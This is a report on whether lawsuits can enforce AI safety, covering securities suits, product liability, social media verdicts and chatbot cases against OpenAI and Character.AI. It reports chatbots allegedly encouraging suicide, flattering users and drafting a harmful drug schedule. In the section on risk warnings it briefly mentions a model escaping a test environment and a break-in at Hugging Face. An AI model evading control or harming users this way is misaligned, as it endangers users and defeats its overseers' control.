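In the early 1990s, companies complained that lawyers sued after any sharp fall in a share price and then used discovery to look for fraud. Settling was often cheaper than fighting the suit. Congress responded by passing the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 over President Clinton's veto.

Under the Act, a complaint must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and set out facts that support a "strong inference" of knowledge or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs* (2007) that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Claimants get no disclosure until they defeat the company's motion to dismiss. The Act's safe harbour also protects a company's forecast if the company gave meaningful warnings with it or did not know it was false.

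Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard (2007) found that suits filed after the Act were more closely linked to signs of fraud, such as corrected accounts and share sales by insiders. This could mean that the Act removed weak suits, or that it made fraud harder to challenge without such signs. Choi, Nelson and Pritchard (2009) tested the second possibility and found that the kinds of suit that had won substantial settlements before 1995 also became less common, especially where there was no corrected account or SEC investigation.

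This second finding matters for AI because a developer that lies about a safety test does not have to correct its financial accounts, and the proof is likely to be in internal messages that investors cannot demand at the start of a lawsuit. They would first need a former employee, a journalist or a regulator to reveal it.

### Who pays?

The law professor John Coffee set out the best-known objection to these suits in *Reforming the Securities Class Action* (2006). If the X-ray company settles, its insurer probably pays most of the $5.6 million and the company pays the rest. Both costs fall on the current shareholders, who did nothing wrong and may have been deceived themselves, while the executives who lied usually pay nothing.

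Coffee called these payments circular. Someone who owns a broad share fund will be a claimant in one case and a shareholder of the company that pays in the next, so the payments roughly cancel out, except that lawyers take part of the money each time. Investors who happened to sell while the price was inflated keep their gains.

Evidence on who pays supports Coffee's argument. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) looked for cases in which outside (non-executive) directors of public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money, and found 13 in 25 years. Insurers also put little pressure on companies to behave better. Baker and Griffith interviewed insurers for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that they did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered.

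Coffee proposed keeping the suits but making the responsible executives pay instead of the company. Circularity is a strong objection to the suits as compensation but a weaker one to them as deterrence, because a payment between shareholders can still embarrass a board or end a chief executive's career.

### Do the suits reduce misreporting?

In 1999, the federal appeals court for the western states read the 1995 Act more strictly than other courts did, which made companies there harder to sue. In *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?*, Hopkins (2018) compared those companies with companies elsewhere, before and after the ruling, and found that misreporting increased where companies had become harder to sue. Comparing companies that were sued with companies that weren't would not show whether suits deter misreporting, because investors sue after fraud has occurred.

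This is good evidence that the threat of a suit deters some misreporting, because the companies did not choose the change. But the court's territory includes Silicon Valley, and the ruling came at the height of the dot-com boom, so the boom may explain part of the increase.

Companies probably fear damage to their reputations more than the payments themselves. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for misreporting between 1978 and 2002. For each dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08. Legal penalties, including class action settlements, made up $0.36 of the extra loss, and damage to the company's reputation made up $2.71. In a companion study of 2,206 people whom the authorities held responsible for misreporting, 93% lost their jobs. But public enforcers had pursued all of these cases, so the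 job losses can't be credited to private suits.

Securities class actions also uncover little fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them and the SEC 7%, while shareholders' lawyers exposed very few. They later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If every exposed fraud led to a settlement at 6.5% of losses, a company considering a lie would expect to pay about two cents for each dollar that investors lost. By Shavell's formula, both the chance of a suit and the size of the payment are far too low to produce proper care on their own.

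### Suits over AI claims

Many of the new suits concern "AI washing", which Insurance Journal (2025) describes as exaggerating or falsifying a company's AI capabilities to investors and the public. No published count covers these suits alone. The midyear edition of Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) reports 15 AI-related suits in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. That category also includes suits about chipmakers, data centres and self-driving cars. Only seven of the 15 concerned the development of AI products, so the number of AI-washing suits is probably well below 15.

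The companies involved are very large. AI-related suits accounted for 13% of the main types of securities class action in that half-year, but for $385 billion, or 73%, of the fall in market value at the end of the periods in dispute. The $385 billion includes falls unrelated to the alleged lies. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026), attributed the imbalance to "a small number of high-impact matters".

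Few of the AI-related suits have produced money so far. The numbers below follow from the percentages in Cornerstone Research's review of 2025.

| Year filed | AI-related suits | Dismissed | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 8 | 14 |

Courts had dismissed 14 of the 22 suits that had ended. Dismissals come earlier than settlements, so the share dismissed should fall as the 2024 suits finish. There are too few cases to show whether AI suits do better or worse than others.

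### Which frontier developers can investors sue?

The fraud-on-the-market theory requires a public market for a company's shares, and until 2026 most specialist AI laboratories were private. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI submitted confidential preliminary paperwork for an IPO in June.

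Shareholders can partly fill an enforcement gap when an AI developer is publicly traded. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 for false statements about a safety framework, but investors can sue over the same statement under Rule 10b-5 if the lie inflated the developer's share price.

SpaceX has largely prevented its shareholders from bringing securities class actions. Its bylaws ban class actions in both court and arbitration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and steer securities-fraud claims into private arbitration, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains. A shareholder who lost $5,000 would have to bring a claim alone, which would cost more than it could recover. SEC guidance of September 2025 had opened the way for such clauses. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of investors objected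 in a letter that no major American company had gone public on these terms before.

SpaceX is incorporated in Texas. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026) argues that companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, could also require arbitration. The argument depends on a narrow reading of a recent Delaware statute. If courts accept it, shareholder suits over AI safety could become rare just as the main developers go public.

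### When is a safety statement specific enough?

Courts dismiss claims over puffery, the legal term for statements so general that no reasonable investor would rely on them. The table shows how this and related rules apply to statements that a publicly traded AI developer might make.

| Statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Safety is our highest priority" | Puffery |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | An opinion; misleading if the company does not believe it or leaves out facts that undercut it |
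| "We will test every future model for dangerous abilities" | A forecast; usually protected if the company gave meaningful warnings |
| "Outside experts tested this model before release", when none did | A false statement of fact; can support a suit |

In 2023, a federal judge in Ohio let investors sue Upstart, a company that uses AI to assess borrowers, over its claims that its model outperformed traditional credit scores, but treated looser praise of the technology as puffery. In 2024, a California judge dismissed a complaint by Tesla's investors over statements about its self-driving software, but allowed an amended one. The judge found that some of the statements were protected forecasts and that the investors had not shown that others were false.

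The closest precedent for a lawsuit over safety claims comes from coal mining. In 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Massey had told investors that its injury rate was better than the industry's, and they sued, alleging that the figures were false. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. AI developers make similar statements when they publish test scores or counts of safety incidents.

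Investors may still struggle to measure their loss. Suppose an AI developer lies about its testing, one of its models causes a disaster, and the shares fall by $5. Perhaps $4 of that reflects the cost of the disaster and $1 reflects the news that the testing was poor. Investors who paid $1 too much for each of 20 million shares have a claim for $20 million. They will want the full $5 a share, or $100 million, arguing that they would never have bought the shares had they known the real risk.

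A federal appeals court rejected that argument in a suit over BP's safety statements before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The court reasoned in 2015 that some investors would have bought the shares anyway at a lower price, so damages could not be based on the full fall in the share price for every investor. Boeing's investors met a similar obstacle when they sued over the company's safety assurances after a panel blew off one of its aircraft in flight in January 2024. Cornerstone Research reports that another appeals court reversed the order letting them sue as a class in July 2026, because their expert had listed possible ways to calculate damages without choosing one.

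### Do warnings protect the developer?

A company that goes public must list the risks of its business. On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) filed its registration statement, the document on which investors base their decision. The risk section is 90 pages long, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company still played down the danger and treated keeping AI under control as an ordinary business matter.

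Such warnings make a suit harder, because investors can't easily complain that they weren't told about a risk in the document. But a warning can mislead if the company describes something as a possibility after it has happened. Facebook warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 an appeals court let investors sue over the warning. Another appeals court took a narrower view in May 2026, in a case about unsold clothes at the retailer Gap. It held that a company need not report every risk that has already materialised, and distinguished industry-wide risks from specific events.

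A model's escape from a test environment, like the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, looks much more like a specific event than a buildup of unsold clothes does. A listed developer that knew of such an escape but warned only that its models "could" evade control would risk a lawsuit.

The law is stricter about the documents used to sell shares in an IPO. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a false statement in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and the safe harbour for forecasts does not apply. Nine cases based only on the 1933 Act settled in 2025, for a median of $32.5 million, or 12.9% of estimated losses. Buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement, which becomes difficult once other shares are trading. The median time from listing to an IPO suit is about 306 days, so most suits over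 the 2026 listings, if there are any, are still to come.

### True statements about unsafe products

Rule 10b-5 governs what a company says about safety and sets no standard for how safe its products must be. A developer does not break the rule by openly admitting that it skipped a test, and it usually does not break it by saying nothing, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone is not a violation. This rule can therefore encourage a company to say less. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make that harder by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks, and shareholders can then help check whether what the developers publish is true.

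Investors' losses are also a poor measure of harm to anyone else. If a developer lies about its testing and releases a dangerous model early, its profits may rise, and investors have no suit until the share price falls. Any money recovered then goes to investors. In the Massey case, the $265 million went to shareholders, and the miners' families had to bring their own claims.

Shareholders can challenge a company's conduct itself through a derivative suit, in which they sue its directors on the company's behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, a Delaware judge ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue the board for failing to oversee aircraft safety. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle, and the company agreed to changes that included adding a director with aviation safety experience. But shareholders in such cases must show bad faith, for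 example that the board made no real effort to monitor a central risk. A board that receives regular safety reports but makes poor decisions about them is usually protected from liability.

Anthropic's shareholders have another way to sue. As Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains, the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of AI. Under Delaware law, shareholders in such a company, if it is listed, can sue to enforce that balance if together they hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An investor who cared more about safety than returns could afford that stake. Winning would be much harder, because the statute protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

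## Can product liability suits set safety standards?

Shareholders can sue an AI developer that lies about safety, but not one that openly sells a dangerous product. People the product injures can sue under product liability law, whatever the company told investors.

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect makes one unit differ from the maker's design, like a car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake line. A design defect affects every unit, because the maker chose an unsafe design. A warning defect means the maker failed to tell users about a danger they would not have noticed.

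Manufacturing defects matter little for AI, since users of a chatbot normally get the same software. Warnings matter more, but a notice that a chatbot can be habit-forming may satisfy a court without changing how teenagers use it. Design claims come closest to setting a safety standard, because a criticism of the design applies to every copy.

### Two tests for a design defect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Jurors need no expert to tell them that parents expect a homework chatbot not to encourage a child to self-harm. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car's wheel assembly behaved in a crash, the California Supreme Court limited the test to matters that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Few jurors could use everyday experience to judge how often a model should refuse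 ambiguous questions about chemistry.

Under the risk–utility test, jurors weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits and the cost of a safer one. Many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. But in California, since *Barker v. Lull* (1978), a claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

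Lawyers often express this comparison with the Hand formula, which comes from a 1947 negligence case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge's owner was careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability.

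Suppose 2 million teenagers use a companion chatbot, and its conversations contribute to four cases of serious self-harm a year, which a court would value at $4 million each. The company could add a detector that interrupts a dangerous conversation and refers the user to a crisis line. It could also hire staff to read every conversation the detector flags.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost (B) | Cases prevented per year | Harm prevented per year (P × L) | Does the formula require it? |
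|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | $3 million | 3 | $12 million | Yes |
| Staff, added to the detector | $10 million | 0.5 | $2 million | No |

By this reasoning, the chatbot is defective without the detector but not without the staff, although the staff would prevent some harm. The detector's $3 million cost includes the inconvenience to users whose harmless conversations it interrupts. This conclusion depends heavily on the estimates. If the detector prevented only one case every two years, it would avert $2 million of harm a year, and the company could reasonably leave it out.

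### What a verdict tells other companies

A regulator that accepted these figures could order every chatbot company to install a detector, while a jury can only award damages against the company being sued. A jury in a later case may also decide differently.

*Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980) shows how juries could impose conflicting safety standards. A New Jersey police officer's patrol car slid off a wet road and struck a steel pole sideways. The car met federal safety standards, but a jury found that its frame was not rigid enough and awarded about $2 million. The appeals court upheld the award but complained that another jury might hold Chrysler liable for a frame that was too rigid, since a stiffer car can be more dangerous in other kinds of crashes.

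In 1973, the law professor James Henderson argued that courts were badly placed to set design standards because changing one feature of a product affects all the others, while a lawsuit concentrates on the feature that hurt one person. Chatbots present the same difficulty. If a company makes its model refuse more medical questions after a user is poisoned, the model may also refuse a nurse who needs an answer quickly but has no part in the poisoned user's lawsuit.

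### Is software a product?

Strict liability applies only to products. If a court treats a chatbot as a service, the claimant has to prove negligence.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass, and suggested that software might be a product too. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom might or might not count as a product, since it conveys information like a book but is also a tool that the user operates.

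The two judges who oversee most of the American social media litigation disagreed on this point. In October 2023, Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court dismissed the strict product liability claims against the platforms but let the negligence claims continue. A month later, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed product claims over some features, including weak parental controls. The difference matters less than it might seem, because jurors applying the risk–utility test consider much the same evidence as jurors in a negligence case.

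### How long the asbestos suits took

British government researchers had linked asbestos dust to lung disease by 1930. Clarence Borel, who installed asbestos insulation in Texas from 1936, sued the manufacturers in 1969 and died of cancer before the trial. In 1973, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict of about $79,000 in his favour. The court held that a manufacturer must test its product, know what an expert would know about its dangers, and warn the people who use it.

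The federal workplace safety agency did not exist when Borel sued, and it issued its first lasting asbestos limit in 1972. Later the litigation went further than the regulators did. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later, and the agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024. American consumption had already fallen from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 15,000 in 2000, and liability was one reason, along with workplace limits, public fear and better substitutes. The suits also uncovered letters from the 1930s in which industry executives agreed to say as little as possible about the danger.

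The asbestos suits were slow and expensive. Carroll and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in 2005 that 730,000 people had filed claims by 2002 and that companies and insurers had spent $70 billion. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, and the rest went to lawyers and other costs. The largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville, went bankrupt in 1982. Many later victims therefore had to claim from a trust that could pay only part of what they were owed. Many of these victims had inhaled the dust decades before Borel won.

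### Suing over design instead of content

The social media lawsuits are more recent and closer to AI. Families began suing in 2022, saying that Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat had addicted their children and damaged their mental health. The main obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A parent who sues because Instagram showed a child harmful posts will usually lose.

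The families' lawyers therefore sued over features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications, which they said harmed children whatever the posts contained. They had a precedent in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men had died in a crash after driving at more than 100 miles an hour while one of them used a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the parents were suing it as the designer of the filter and not as a publisher.

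Critics reply that design and content are inseparable, because autoplay cannot addict people to videos they don't want to watch. Gonzalez Rogers partly agreed, ruling in November 2023 that Section 230 barred product claims over the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, since a platform that adopted them would publish less. Kuhl was more receptive to the families. Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that she rejected the Section 230 defence again in November 2025 and sent three cases to bellwether trials, test trials chosen from many similar cases to show how juries and judges respond.

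Chatbot makers will find it harder to use Section 230, because it protects a service against liability for information that someone else provides, and a chatbot composes its own answers. The makers are more likely to rely on the First Amendment's protection of speech. Plaintiffs will also have more trouble arguing that the design alone caused the harm, because a chatbot's design affects users mainly through the words it produces.

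### The K.G.M. verdict

The first of the three trials concerned a woman of 20, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled beforehand for undisclosed sums. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified during the five-week trial. On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence and failure to warn. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, Meta must pay 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's owner, Google, the other $1.8 million.

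The jury's answers give other companies little guidance. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors found that the company was negligent "in the design or operation of YouTube" and that this was a substantial factor in causing harm. They also found that a reasonable platform would have warned users of a danger to minors. The form did not require them to identify which features were involved in the negligence or what warning would have been enough, so a rival could not tell from the form whether to remove autoplay, limit notifications or do something else.

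On 9 June, Kuhl refused to order a new trial. She reasoned that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and that the jury had heard repeated instructions not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta and YouTube both appealed in July (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*, 2026). The second trial, against Meta and Snap, was due in late July, but the court began choosing jurors only in the autumn, according to Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*.

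The companies also tried to stop the federal cases before trial. Defendants can normally appeal only after a final judgment, but Meta argued that Section 230 gave it a right not to face trial. Nguyen's opinion in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), issued on 10 August, dismissed the appeal. The court held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from a lawsuit, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains. The ruling allowed more than 3,000 federal suits to continue, by the count in Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). It did not settle whether the design theory is correct. If the California appeal courts reject that theory, K.G.M. could lose her award and many of the other state claims would weaken.

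Six million dollars is a small sum for companies of this size, but they face 3,000 federal suits. If each cost them as much as K.G.M.'s, they would owe $18 billion. This figure is only an illustration, since some claimants will lose and others will settle for less.

### New Mexico and the school districts

Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes that a New Mexico jury also found against Meta the day before the K.G.M. verdict. That case was public enforcement, because the state's attorney general sued under consumer protection law, accusing Meta of misleading the public about dangers to children, including sexual exploitation. The jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. In August, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, for a total of nearly $1 billion.

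School districts have had mixed results suing the platforms for negligence and for public nuisance, a tort that covers unreasonable interference with rights shared by the public. They want the platforms to pay for counsellors and for dealing with disruption in class. In June 2024, Kuhl dismissed the claims of four districts in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, reasoning that the districts are not themselves addicted or physically injured (Insurance Journal, 2024). Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeal court agreed with her in November 2026.

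In the federal cases, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) instead let nuisance claims proceed under the laws of nineteen states. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called nuisance "a flexible mechanism to redress evolving means for causing harm". In February 2026 she sent a rural Kentucky district's claims to trial, and Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026) put the number of similar suits at more than 1,000. All four companies settled with the Kentucky district before the trial, and the next trial is set for February 2027. So far, a district's ability to recover its costs has depended largely on which court heard its claim. The November ruling may narrow the difference for California districts, because federal judges usually follow state appeal courts on questions of state law.

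### The states' settlement with Meta

The most detailed safety rules from this litigation are in a settlement that public officials won. California and other states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had misled the public about the dangers of Instagram and Facebook and collected data from children under 13. Four of the states went to trial before Judge Gonzalez Rogers on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. According to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, the judge entered the agreement as a consent judgment the same day, which makes it a court order. ComplexDiscovery reports that Texas has a separate deal worth more than $1 billion.

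Some of the terms depend on Meta's competitors, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain.

| Term | Meta alone | If TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent duties and payments |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for users under 18 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments to the states over ten years | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

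Only a parent can lift the limits. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must also silence notifications to minors at night and during school hours, answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, stop offering them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and let them choose a non-personalised feed. It must also introduce measures to detect users' ages.

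### What did the private suits contribute?

Unlike the families, the states could enforce the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that does not let private parties sue. It requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting young children's data. In her June 2026 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers noted that nobody disputed that Meta had not met those requirements, though Meta denied that it had to. The states also started before most families had sued, when a group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021 after the former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal research.

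The private suits probably still helped. The states' case was part of the same multidistrict litigation, a procedure that puts similar federal suits before one judge for disclosure and early rulings. According to the privacy group EPIC, the states relied heavily on internal Meta research and messages obtained through disclosure. The families' lawyers wanted evidence about the same features from the same company, so they and the states could share some of the work. Five months before Meta settled, the K.G.M. verdict also showed the company that jurors would blame the design of its apps.

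It is impossible to say how much the verdict contributed to the settlement. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributed the settlement to evidence emerging in the states' own trial and to pending legislation in California. The New Mexico case had also cost Meta far more than K.G.M.'s. The settlement did not end the private suits, since individuals and school districts kept their claims. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying "to stop the bleeding" from those suits and would fail. The private suits therefore put some pressure on Meta to settle, but the time limits and other product rules came from the states.

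### How close is the settlement to a regulator's rulebook?

Much of the consent judgment resembles regulation. It sets numerical limits and deadlines and applies to every young American user, whereas the K.G.M. verdict awarded money to one woman and required no change to either app. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Swift (2026) describes the auditor, which New Mexico had been unable to get in its own court order, as the main enforcement tool.

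A settlement may even go further than a regulator could. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred the families' product claims over missing time limits and night-time blocks, yet Meta agreed to both in the settlement. The think tank AEI reports the criticism that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them, and that the settlement is "regulatory capture via litigation". Supporters see an advantage in settling because a company can agree to restrictions that the government might not be allowed to impose. But the public had no chance to comment on the terms, which Meta helped to write.

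Meta's part in the drafting may explain some omissions. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the settlement does not restrict endless scrolling, although it was one of the main features at issue in the litigation. The auditor's recommendations are not binding, but Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness. The audit reports will probably stay confidential, so parents may never learn how well the measures work. Parents normally cannot enforce a consent judgment, because they are not parties to it.

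A regulator could also bind the whole industry and revise its rules as evidence came in. The settlement binds only Meta, for ten years, and TikTok and YouTube can refuse to join. Even if they join, a new app could release Meta from the stricter limits if it had at least 5 million teenage users and they spent at least 30 minutes a day on it for four consecutive months.

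## What have lawsuits against AI companies achieved so far?

Claimants in suits over AI chatbots have won some early rulings, one emergency order and settlements on undisclosed terms, but none of the leading cases has reached a jury. Most of them name OpenAI or Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, though a class action over sexual deepfakes targets xAI's chatbot, Grok. The first chatbot suits came about two years after the first wave of suits over social media.

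### The Character.AI ruling and settlement

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. In January 2025, as Futurism reported, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech.

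Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. A judge at that stage assumes that the claimant's account is true and asks only whether it would support a valid claim, so Conway did not find that the chatbot caused the boy's death. On the First Amendment, she said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star, describes this as a rejection "at least for now". Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents Garcia, went further than the ruling when it told its readers that the outputs are not protected speech at all, since no human intends them. Conway also allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' First Amendment rights, so the defence could have come back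 at trial.

Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for her claims about ideas the characters expressed. Garcia could therefore argue that an app without a working age check was defective. This was the first significant ruling to apply product liability to a chatbot, and lawyers in later cases rely on it.

No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. AI Productivity, a trade site, notes that a settlement sets no precedent. The parties kept the terms private, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies paid, whether they promised to change the app, or what their internal documents showed about the risks. Other developers can learn from the case that such a suit may survive a motion to dismiss, but not what would make a companion chatbot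 safe.

OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia two days before Conway's ruling. The radio host Mark Walters had sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement, a claim the journalist soon realised was untrue. The judge found no evidence of carelessness, since OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system that invents falsehoods about people, but the judge replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable however careful it was. The ruling is a setback for Ramakrishnan's view that releasing a risky model can itself be negligent, although a court might think differently about a model that contributed to a death than about a false statement that its only reader didn't believe.

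### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The parents say ChatGPT became their son's confidant and that OpenAI never stopped the dangerous conversations, although it could detect them and already blocked requests for copyrighted material. If they can prove this, the comparison with copyright blocking would help them under the risk–utility test, because it suggests that a safer design was available and affordable.

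In November, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts dating back to years before he began using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

Seven more suits followed that month, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025). On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (Superior Court of California, 2026). Coordination is California's counterpart to the multidistrict litigation in the social media cases. Each family keeps its own claim, which suits chatbot cases better than a class action would.

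The claimants who asked for coordination blame features that every user encountered, including a memory that stored intimate details, imitation of human empathy, and sycophancy (agreeing with users and flattering them). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* identifies the product at issue as GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

OpenAI supported coordinating the lawsuits. Raine's father and the bank representing another victim's estate opposed it. They had some reason to, because the order paused motions to force disclosure and further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. Raine's parents had sued first but now had to wait for the other plaintiffs.

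By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date or ruling on whether the claims are legally valid had become public by then, so as far as is known, the coordinated cases have not created new law.

None of the first eight cases could use SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, because it took effect only in January 2026. Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* counts five wrongful-death claims among the eight, and four cases that rely on negligence per se. Those four cite much older criminal statutes, including California's ban on helping someone commit suicide. A court that accepts this argument would apply a rule written for people to the design of a chatbot.

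In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California court over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that kept her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they argue the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

### Violence against other people

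Cases in which a user attacks someone else raise an additional problem, because American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, because of the therapist's relationship with the patient.

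A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no duty to warn anyone.

On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reports a claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities. Families of the dead and injured filed seven suits in San Francisco on 29 April. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that in September more families alleged that executives responsible for public relations had overruled the safety team's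 advice to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this.

Even if the families prove what OpenAI knew, knowledge alone does not create a duty. A court would have to decide whether a company's relationship with a chatbot user is enough like a therapist's with a patient to create one. OpenAI can say it has hundreds of millions of users and cannot assess each one as a therapist would. The families can reply that they are asking it to act on an account it had already picked out.

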